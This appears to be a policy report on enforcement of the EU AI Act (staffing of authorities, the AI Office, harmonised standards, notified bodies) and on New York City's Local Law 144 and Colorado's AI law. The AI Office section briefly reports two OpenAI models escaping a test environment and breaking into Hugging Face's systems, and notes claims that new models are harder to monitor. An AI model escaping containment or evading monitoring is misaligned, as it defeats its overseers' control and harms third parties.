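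Neither the institute's tracker nor the Commission's list records how many people work on AI at each authority, or what they cost. The obvious place to look for these figures is the reports that governments must send the Commission every two years under Article 70.

Market surveillance authorities can demand the source code of a high-risk system if the documents and data prove insufficient. CMS thinks most authorities would find the code too difficult to interpret, and concludes that the power is excessive. Its doubt about their skills is plausible, even though it advises companies that would prefer to keep their code private. But if authorities can't use the power because they can't read the code, giving them engineers would solve that problem just as well as taking the power away would.

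### What did the fundamental rights bodies receive?

All 27 EU countries have named the bodies that can use Article 77. The Future of Life Institute's figures for June 2026 add up to 213 bodies, ranging from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. Governments did much better here than with the other authorities, but the task was much easier because they only had to list bodies that already enforced rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Most governments needed no new law to do this.

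Article 77 lets these bodies request the documents the Act requires about an AI system if they need them to do their existing jobs. For example, if a woman complains to an equality body that a hiring program rejected her because of her sex, the body can ask for that program's documents. Before the Act, it might have had to rely on whatever the employer chose to disclose, and the employer might have known little about how the program worked.

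The Act provides no funding for this power. Article 70 requires adequate resources only for market surveillance and notifying authorities, so a government can leave its equality body's budget unchanged without breaching that article. Any new staff must be funded from national budgets, and whether they are funded may differ for each of the 213 bodies. A single complicated case could take up much of the time that Latvia's Ombudsman, the only body its government named, has for AI.

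When documents are not enough to show whether a system broke the law, a rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. This is a sensible way to share scarce engineers, but it works only if that authority exists. In June 2026, the four rights bodies in Greece and the 19 in Austria had no market surveillance authority to ask.

The rights bodies probably lack the capacity for their role under Article 77, but few cases have tested this, and it is too early to tell how much it matters in practice. Because the EU postponed the rules for the high-risk systems that the article covers, companies do not have to produce most of the documents until December 2027. The rights bodies have a year to find people who can read them.

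### The AI Office's powers and staff

The AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, a year after those rules began to apply. It can now demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to do so, and order the developer to correct a problem. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

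The unit that uses these powers had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office as a whole is larger, since other units promote research and help companies adopt AI. By late September the safety unit had about 40 people, and staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement, according to a *New York Times* report summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

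AI Founders, a Czech technology site, reported in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) that eight think tanks had asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's team from 36 to 160 people by 2030. Their request is weaker evidence of a shortage than CISA's vacancies, because 160 is the campaigners' figure, not the AI Office's own target. AI Founders expected a team of 36 to act mainly on complaints instead of inspecting companies systematically.

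The office began using its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most capable models, those that could pose "systemic risk", had to answer extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the office, so he saw the process directly, but from the companies' side.

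The number of companies is less certain. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 received requests, but it gives the date as September 1, and Mätzler's date is more reliable. If that number is right, the unit had roughly one person per company.

A team of that size can probably read thirty sets of answers, but checking whether they are true is a much larger job, especially when a company describes tests that only its own staff have run. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a developer used and how its models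 performed in tests.

An incident in July 2026 had already raised doubts about the office's access to information. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The office did not yet have its enforcement powers at the time.

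Those powers might not have been enough anyway. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so *The New York Times* described the break-in as a murky area for enforcement. The office's authority is also limited until August 2027, because developers have until then to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the rules.

According to Uuk's summary of a report in *Rapporteur*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had occurred, how these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about claims that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was still depending on the companies to describe their own failures.

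By late November, every publicly known use of the new powers was a request for information. The open letter urged the Commission to go further if necessary by evaluating models, removing them from the market and imposing fines. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. But less than four months is a short time to build a case against a large company, so the absence of fines is little evidence of whether the office could impose one. A better test will be whether it can check the answers it has received, and whether it orders access to a model when an answer looks wrong.

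### Do the rules work without an authority?

Companies must obey the Act whether or not their country has appointed anyone to enforce it, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member country. They also have practical reasons to comply before an authority is in place, since customers may ask for proof and an authority appointed later can examine products already on sale. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on the Act's transparency rules by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

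Those transparency rules took effect on August 2. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to an AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. On August 6, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the Danish government had not yet decided which authorities would supervise the rules. The previous government had introduced a bill to designate them, but it lapsed because of the March election. The responsible ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

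Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said the rules were not symbolic and that companies and public authorities had to follow them. But a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry objected that companies could not put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and needed an authority to advise them on what the rules required.

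So the obligations did bind Danish companies, but without an authority, careful companies had to guess what the rules meant and careless ones had less reason to worry. The loss of a complaints route is particularly damaging because the Commission calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to enforcement. Denmark is one of the nine countries that the Future of Life Institute counted as having both authorities. It had appointed them under a 2025 law, which evidently did not settle who would supervise the transparency rules. The institute's count for August would have been lower if it had asked whether each country had an authority for every rule in force.

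Authorities in other countries can fill part of the gap. If a company sells the same chatbot in Estonia and Finland, the Finnish authority can order the company to correct it and must report its actions to the Commission and the other countries. The correction would usually reach Estonia too, because a company would rarely build an unlawful version for Estonia alone.

This helps people much less when the system affecting them operates in only one country. The Act bans certain forms of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or character and treats them worse as a result. If a Greek town built its own software to do this, a Finnish inspector would have no product in Finland to investigate. Greece itself had no market surveillance authority in June 2026. The Greek data protection authority could act if the town had also broken data protection law, but it could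 not enforce the AI Act's ban.

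## Could private standards bodies and certifiers do what the EU AI Act asked of them?

An inspector cannot test a hiring program with the text of the AI Act alone. The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include software used in hiring, education and border control, as well as AI that keeps certain products safe. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but gives no figure and no way to measure it. The EU left such details to two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. Their standards were due in 2025, but they published the first in July 2026, the same month the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

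### From a legal duty to a test

Since 1985 the EU has limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies. The European Commission described how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The accuracy requirement has to pass through five steps:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks for a standard. Its current request for AI standards, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including accuracy, risk management and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC may decline a request, whereas an agency cannot decline a statute.
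2. **Drafting.** A joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the standard. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and outsiders can comment on a draft during a public enquiry.
3. **Assessment.** The Commission checks whether the finished standard matches the Act and the request.
4. **Citation.** If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
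5. **Presumption.** Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

A developer may ignore the standard, but then it has to show in some other way that its system complies. If it follows the standard, its system is presumed to comply, and an inspector who still thinks the system is too inaccurate has to explain why. NIST's voluntary standards carry no such presumption under a general AI law. The European Parliament or a member country can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

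### How accurate is accurate enough?

The Commission's request defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. Statistical accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is only one way to measure this. The standard must require developers to choose a measure, declare the level their system reaches and check it reliably. It must also set measures and levels for particular kinds of system "where justified".

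Suppose two programs screen the same 500 men and 500 women for a job, and 200 of each are qualified. Each program accepts ten unqualified men and ten unqualified women. The first rejects 40 qualified men and 40 qualified women, while the second rejects 20 qualified men and 60 qualified women. Both make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so both are 90 percent accurate, but the second rejects 30 percent of qualified women and only 10 percent of qualified men.

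Both programs would meet a standard that required 90 percent accuracy. To exclude the second, JTC 21 would have to require separate error rates for women and men and decide how large a gap to allow. Engineers can calculate the gap, but whether to accept one of two points and reject one of twenty is a question about discrimination, and EU equality law gives no number for them to copy.

The committee could avoid the question by writing a procedural standard that requires each developer to pick a measure, justify it and report the result. The developer would then decide how much unequal treatment to accept, and the only thing an inspector could easily check is whether the developer had followed the procedure.

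The Commission's criteria for assessing standards make this choice harder. Under a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting legal requirements. A limit on the gap between women and men would meet the first two criteria but arguably interpret the law. In its request, the Commission tells CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights, but does not give those experts the final decision on such questions.

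### The missed deadlines

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission makes its first request, with standards due by April 30, 2025 |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request and moves the deadline to August 31, 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the last quarter of 2026 |
| July 2026 | They publish the first standard, EN 18286, on quality management |
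| October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect |

The second deadline was hardly realistic. The Commission set it 69 days ahead, although CEN and CENELEC had warned of delays nine months earlier. The deadline therefore failed Porter and colleagues' criterion that a duty should be achievable, which applies to dates as well as tasks.

EN 18286 covers the ninth of the ten areas. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it specifies how an AI provider should set up and maintain a quality management system, including documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates the standard's adoption to July 12 and its entry into force to October 14. No other standard under the request appears to have gained legal effect by early December. An inspector can therefore use a standard to check how a company manages its work,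 but has none for deciding whether the company's hiring program is accurate enough.

The Commission accepted that the subject was "technically complex and novel" when it extended the deadline. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, said that JTC 21 took a long time to reach agreement because it was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and that regulators wanted standards in areas with no existing state of the art.

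The committee also could not simply adopt an existing international standard. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI, unsuitable because its concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's. The Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights, whereas management standards usually assess risk against an organisation's own objectives. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the European drafts and found problems with the requirements' level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

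In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC told JTC 21 to form a small group of experts, all already active in the work, to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The boards also cut the number of stages before publication. CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

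Some of this looks like delay by a capable body. JTC 21 finished a standard, EN 18286, that the Commission accepted, with much the same people and powers as before. But EN 18286 covers quality management, a subject on which standards bodies have written standards for decades, so it was probably among the easier parts of the request. Standards for accuracy and robustness are harder to write. If nobody has an accepted method for testing a property of an AI system, the problem is technical feasibility in Guha and colleagues' sense, and a few more months of drafting may produce a procedure but no accepted test.

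### What did the digital omnibus change?

The postponement came in the AI Omnibus, the set of amendments that also widened the AI Office's role. The AI Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is part of a wider "digital omnibus" package meant to simplify EU technology law. The European Parliament approved the regulation on June 16, 2026, and the Council approved it on June 29. It took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

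Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, now start on December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

Late standards were a main stated reason for the new dates, but not the only one. The regulation's preamble cites delays in standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities, and says that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs without justification. Parliament's statement on the deal, republished in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, describes the postponement as a way to ensure that standards and other support are ready in time.

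The omnibus also makes changes that the late standards do not explain. It bans AI systems that make fake intimate images of real people without their consent, weakens companies' duty to train staff about AI, narrows the definition of a safety component, and moves most AI in machinery under separate machinery rules. Lawmakers spoke of simplification and competitiveness as well as readiness, so some might have wanted a delay even if the standards had been on time.

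The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules start a set period after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This gave companies certainty, but the rules will now start even if the standards are not available.

The schedule is tight but possible. EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after it was adopted. If CEN and CENELEC finish the remaining standards by the end of 2026 and the Commission assesses them equally fast, companies will have about eight months to apply them before December 2027. But the Commission would have to assess standards for most of the ten areas at once, and a developer may need to collect new data or redesign a product to meet a standard. The Commission's request also expires on February 28, 2027, so a further delay would probably require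 another extension.

The omnibus also added to the standards bodies' work. The Commission is to request more standards, "without undue delay", for companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product laws. The preamble mentions no extra money or experts for JTC 21. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, a problem that finished standards would not solve. But the point about time also applies to the standards, because a postponement helps only if the committee can use it to finish them.

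Some effects of the delay will last beyond the new start date. A developer that puts a high-risk system on the market before that date can keep selling that type of system without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as its design does not change significantly. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from the rules for years. The original Act was stricter with systems used by public authorities, which had to comply by August 2030 in any case, according to *The AI Act* (Zenner, 2024), a list of the duties that the law gives to member countries.

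### Which systems need an outside certifier?

A *notified body* is a certifier, usually private, that a notifying authority has approved. These bodies already certify goods such as medical devices and lifts. The AI Act requires their involvement less often than the term "high-risk" might suggest.

| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | The developer |
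| Biometric systems, if the developer fully applies harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Biometric systems, if no such standards exist or the developer does not fully apply them | A notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where an outside check is needed | The market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
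| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

The Commission itself is responsible for outside assessments of systems that the AI Office supervises. This may give its small enforcement staff another task, though probably for few systems.

Late standards could increase the need for certifiers. A company that sells face recognition may assess its own system only if it can apply harmonised standards. If those standards are still missing in December 2027, the company will need a notified body, which will have no harmonised standard to test against. Most developers of hiring software will assess themselves with or without harmonised standards. Their first outside check may come from a market surveillance authority after the product is on sale, so they depend less on certifiers and more on clear standards.

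There seems to be no published count of the notified bodies approved under the AI Act, though the Commission lists approved certifiers in its NANDO database. The number was probably very small in mid-2026, because a country needs a notifying authority before it can approve anyone, and only nine countries had appointed both of their required authorities. There was also no list of codes for the kinds of AI a body was competent to assess. The omnibus supplied one in July, with separate codes for products, biometric systems and underlying technologies.

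The authority that approves a certifier must examine its competence, give other countries a chance to object, check its subcontractors and keep monitoring it afterwards. The omnibus lets a certifier apply once for approval under both the AI Act and an older product law, if that law has a suitable procedure. It also allows certifiers approved under those older laws to assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from July 27, 2026.

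That shortcut makes sense because a body that certifies heart monitors already understands the device and its patients, but it may not know how to test a model that reads the heart signal. The 18 months end in January 2028, about half a year before the rules for AI in products take effect. Companies can seek certificates early, but a certifier that waits until 2028 to apply for full approval could be unable to assess AI just as demand rises. A shortage is therefore plausible, but there is no evidence yet that developers are being turned away.

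### Who sits on the committee?

CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who draft standards. Their employers usually pay for their time, which favours organisations that can spare skilled staff for years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI.

The Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21, according to a March 2025 questionnaire. This weakens the claim that industry has a majority, but "independent" experts may include consultants with industry clients, and a headcount does not show who writes the text. The Commission holds no official statistics on the committee's makeup, and the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed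 each expert, not the expert's employer.

Civil society has some influential positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on making the process more inclusive. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, has experts in every working group and helped write EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

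ANEC, the trade unions and the environmental coalition have little money for the range of work they do. EU operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the unions, and those sums support work on every kind of standard. At €100,000 per expert, the unions' grant would pay for fewer than four people. The environmental coalition, which receives €833,000, follows the AI work but takes little part in technical discussions.

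The Commission also defended industry's role. Turning a legal requirement into a specification takes technical skill, and the people who build AI systems know which tests are practical. This is a strong argument for involving them when the committee decides how to measure an error rate. It is much weaker when the committee decides how large a gap between women and men to allow, because engineers are no better qualified than others to judge that, and their employers may have to pay for a stricter limit.

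### Can private bodies write part of EU law?

In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the EU's Court of Justice held that a European institution may give private bodies clearly defined tasks under its supervision, but not broad discretion to make policy. Critics argue that deciding what counts as acceptable accuracy or risk in hiring or policing involves such discretion.

The usual reply is that CEN and CENELEC cannot bind anyone, because developers can choose another way to comply and a standard has no effect under the Act until the Commission cites it. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law, partly because the Commission has a duty to monitor the drafting and check the result. The reply therefore depends on how thoroughly the Commission supervises the work.

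The Commission supervises quite closely. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that oversees the Act, and its own experts assess finished standards. But it told the Ombudsman that it could not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard met the legal requirements. If the sensitive choice is part of the technical content, as in the hiring example, the Commission may have no grounds to replace a defensible number with a better one. It can refuse a standard that protects people too weakly, but refusal would add delay when the EU has already run out of time.

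There is also a dispute over who may read the standards. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that the public interest required disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The online shop iTeh Standards sells EN 18286 as a download, but since the standard was cited in October 2026, people should also be able to request it from the Commission, which acknowledges a duty to disclose such standards.

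The ruling does not clearly cover the drafting of standards. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the participating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the organisations' commercial interests. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covered agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

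Anjinho closed the case on November 25 without finding maladministration by the Commission, according to the case record (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Anjinho nevertheless called for greater openness. The complaint about secrecy largely stands, because citizens can read the rule once it applies to them but cannot easily find out who argued for it.

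The Commission could also write the rules itself. Article 41 of the Act lets it adopt *common specifications*, which create the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, if the standards bodies miss their deadline or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. They missed their August 2025 deadline, which appears to allow the Commission to use this power. But in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, which creates no such presumption, and would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

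Common specifications would give the decision about hiring errors to the Commission, a public institution that answers to Parliament. The technical problem would remain, and the Commission would need people to write the specifications. Its review of the drafts in 2025 occupied about a dozen officials, and writing a standard from scratch is more work than commenting on one. It seems more practical for the Commission to set only the few limits that depend on fundamental rights, such as when developers must compare error rates between groups, and leave measurement methods to JTC 21.

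## How have US states and cities fared when they gave AI duties to existing departments?

New York City has chosen a way to measure whether hiring software treats women and men differently, while CEN and CENELEC are still working on that question. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to publish specific figures on the people their software selects. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023, and state auditors have examined the department's first two years of enforcement. The main state laws on AI are much newer, and two of them take effect in January 2027.

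### What New York City employers must do

New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job candidates and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

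The auditor has to calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group. Suppose a tool advances 50 of the 100 men and 45 of the 100 women it screens. The selection rates are 50 and 45 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 45 divided by 50, or 0.9. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

Local Law 144 has no such limit, so it allows an employer whose tool scores 0.5 to publish the result and keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, says that other laws still prohibit discrimination. The city chose the measure but left the harder question of how large a gap to allow to those other laws.

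### Why the consumer department?

The council added the law to the city code's consumer and worker protection rules and assigned DCWP to write detailed rules and enforce them. This suited a law about paperwork, because DCWP has to check that employers obtained an audit, published it and sent the notices. The city's Commission on Human Rights handles claims that a tool discriminated against someone.

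DCWP still needs technical judgment to decide whether a tool falls under the law and whether an audit is sound. Its own rules made the first decision harder. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that two employers could use the same model and only one be covered, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The employer makes that judgment first, and in private. The city also has power over local employers but not over software vendors elsewhere, which usually hold the code and training data.

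### Complaints about software that applicants cannot see

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints. It asks complainants to name the tool, describe the job and explain the suspected violation, but someone rejected after uploading a résumé seldom knows that any software was involved. An employer that illegally sends no notice looks the same from the outside as one that uses no tool, so applicants don't find out that they have something to complain about.

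Complaints are more useful when workers can see the violation. A 2025 DCWP settlement required Starbucks to pay $38.9 million over violations affecting more than 15,000 workers, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Levine Unveils 2026 Edition of the Employer Violations Dashboard* (2026). The case came under the Fair Workweek Law, which requires stable and predictable schedules, and a barista can tell when a manager has cut a shift. The settlement shows that DCWP can take on a large employer, so its weak record on hiring software probably has more to do with the subject than with its general ability to enforce the law.

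Accounts differ on whether DCWP must wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation. But Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that state auditors found DCWP could enforce the law proactively but rarely did. The law's text mostly supports the auditors. It lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation without requiring a complaint first, although it includes no specific right to inspect software. DCWP's commissioner also has a general power to issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

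### 391 employers and 18 published audits

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the rules. Others may have sent notices by email, put the audit in an obscure part of their website, or ignored the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. DCWP has the same problem unless it asks employers what software they use.

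Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private. The researchers calculated that non-compliance could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, they suggested that lawyers may tell clients it is less risky to break Local Law 144 than to publish evidence for such a suit. Almost all the impact ratios they found were above 0.8, which may mean that the tools were fair or that employers published only favorable results.

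Even without enforcement, the law led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That may have protected some applicants, but it also makes the lack of published audits even harder to interpret, because an employer that hasn't published one may no longer use the tools.

### What the published audits leave out

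In a later study of the audits' quality, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so the team, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, spent hundreds of hours on company websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, covering only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had erased earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address. The team could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use.

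Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding that almost all ratios were above 0.8, because a single audit can contain many ratios.

Missing data makes even the good results uncertain. In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the required calculations leave those people out. In the example above, suppose the tool also screened 40 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced 45 of 140 women, or 32 percent, and the impact ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.64. If it advanced all 40, the ratio rises to 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that reported how many people had missing data. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that these people are unlikely to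 all belong to one group. When they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28 percent, still enough to make a good audit result weak evidence that a tool is fair.

Other audits provided little information about the tool. The rules allow auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, but do not specify what the data must look like. One auditor generated applicants' scores at random. An employer using a tool for the first time can also rely on an audit of other companies' applicants, even if those companies set a different passing score. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Employers or vendors hire the auditors, who do not need DCWP's approval.

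Most of these practices were legal. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset of the problems to breaches of the rules, so even an agency with enough staff to enforce Local Law 144 fully could have left applicants with poor information. Fixing that requires a better law or better rules. DCWP shares some responsibility for the gaps because it wrote the rules.

### The State Comptroller's audit

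On December 2, 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read policies, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and rechecked the department's work on 32 companies.

DCWP had received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). One reason may be that complaints were not getting through. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

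DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, several of which may involve the same company. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. The companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had made of employers with published audits, so the comparison covers only employers that had at least tried to comply.

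Limited capacity only partly explains why DCWP found one problem and the auditors found 17. The department acknowledged that it had little technical skill of its own and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. But it had arranged for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation to help, and did not consult that office when deciding whether companies had broken the law. It also did not use its own enforcement workbook. Lack of authority or access cannot explain the difference, because DCWP and the auditors worked from the same published audits.

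DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence, since it had few ways of finding any. When *Auditing the Audits* appeared in 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. The Comptroller's audit describes enforcement actions as rare, so DCWP may have taken a few without publicity.

### What New York City has changed since

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, DCWP promised to clarify how to file a complaint, train staff to route complaints, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified.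 The reforms should help people who already suspect a violation but do little for applicants who do not know that software rejected them.

The department has since gained resources and a more aggressive leader. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine set out an AI strategy in October that emphasized enforcing existing laws.

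It is unclear how much of this has extended to Local Law 144. Many of the initiatives WilmerHale describes concern prices and subscriptions, and the firm has an interest in stressing the risk because it advises companies facing investigations. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation was still telling employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) that enforcement could tighten quickly "if" DCWP carried out the recommendations. That month, the department's web page on the law listed no new rules.

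The City Council has mostly worked on other parts of the problem. In November 2025 it voted to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability for AI that the city itself uses (New York City Council, 2025). New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect city employees, but adds no powers over private employers. A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May 2026 comes closer, as it would set up an AI oversight office inside DCWP to take complaints and recommend enforcement.

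### Colorado rewrote its law before it began

Colorado's attorney general was supposed to enforce one of the first broad state laws on AI, but the law never took effect. It covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the governor had doubts from the start and asked the legislature to revise the law before it took effect.

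| Date | What happened to Colorado's AI law |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the Colorado AI Act, due to start on February 1, 2026 |
| Early 2025 | The legislature fails to agree on amendments in its regular session |
| August 2025 | A special session moves the start to June 30, 2026, but agrees on nothing else |
| October 2025 | Polis sets up a working group to draft a compromise |
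| April 2026 | xAI sues, the Justice Department joins the case, and the attorney general agrees not to enforce the act for the time being |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs SB 26-189, which repeals and replaces the act |
| January 1, 2027 | The new law is due to start, and the attorney general's rules are due |

Colorado's 2024 act required companies to assess the effects of high-risk systems and report known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. This gave the attorney general a good source of information. EPIC notes that the new law removes both requirements, along with the duty to take care to avoid discrimination. The attorney general will have less to review but will have to learn of problems in other ways.

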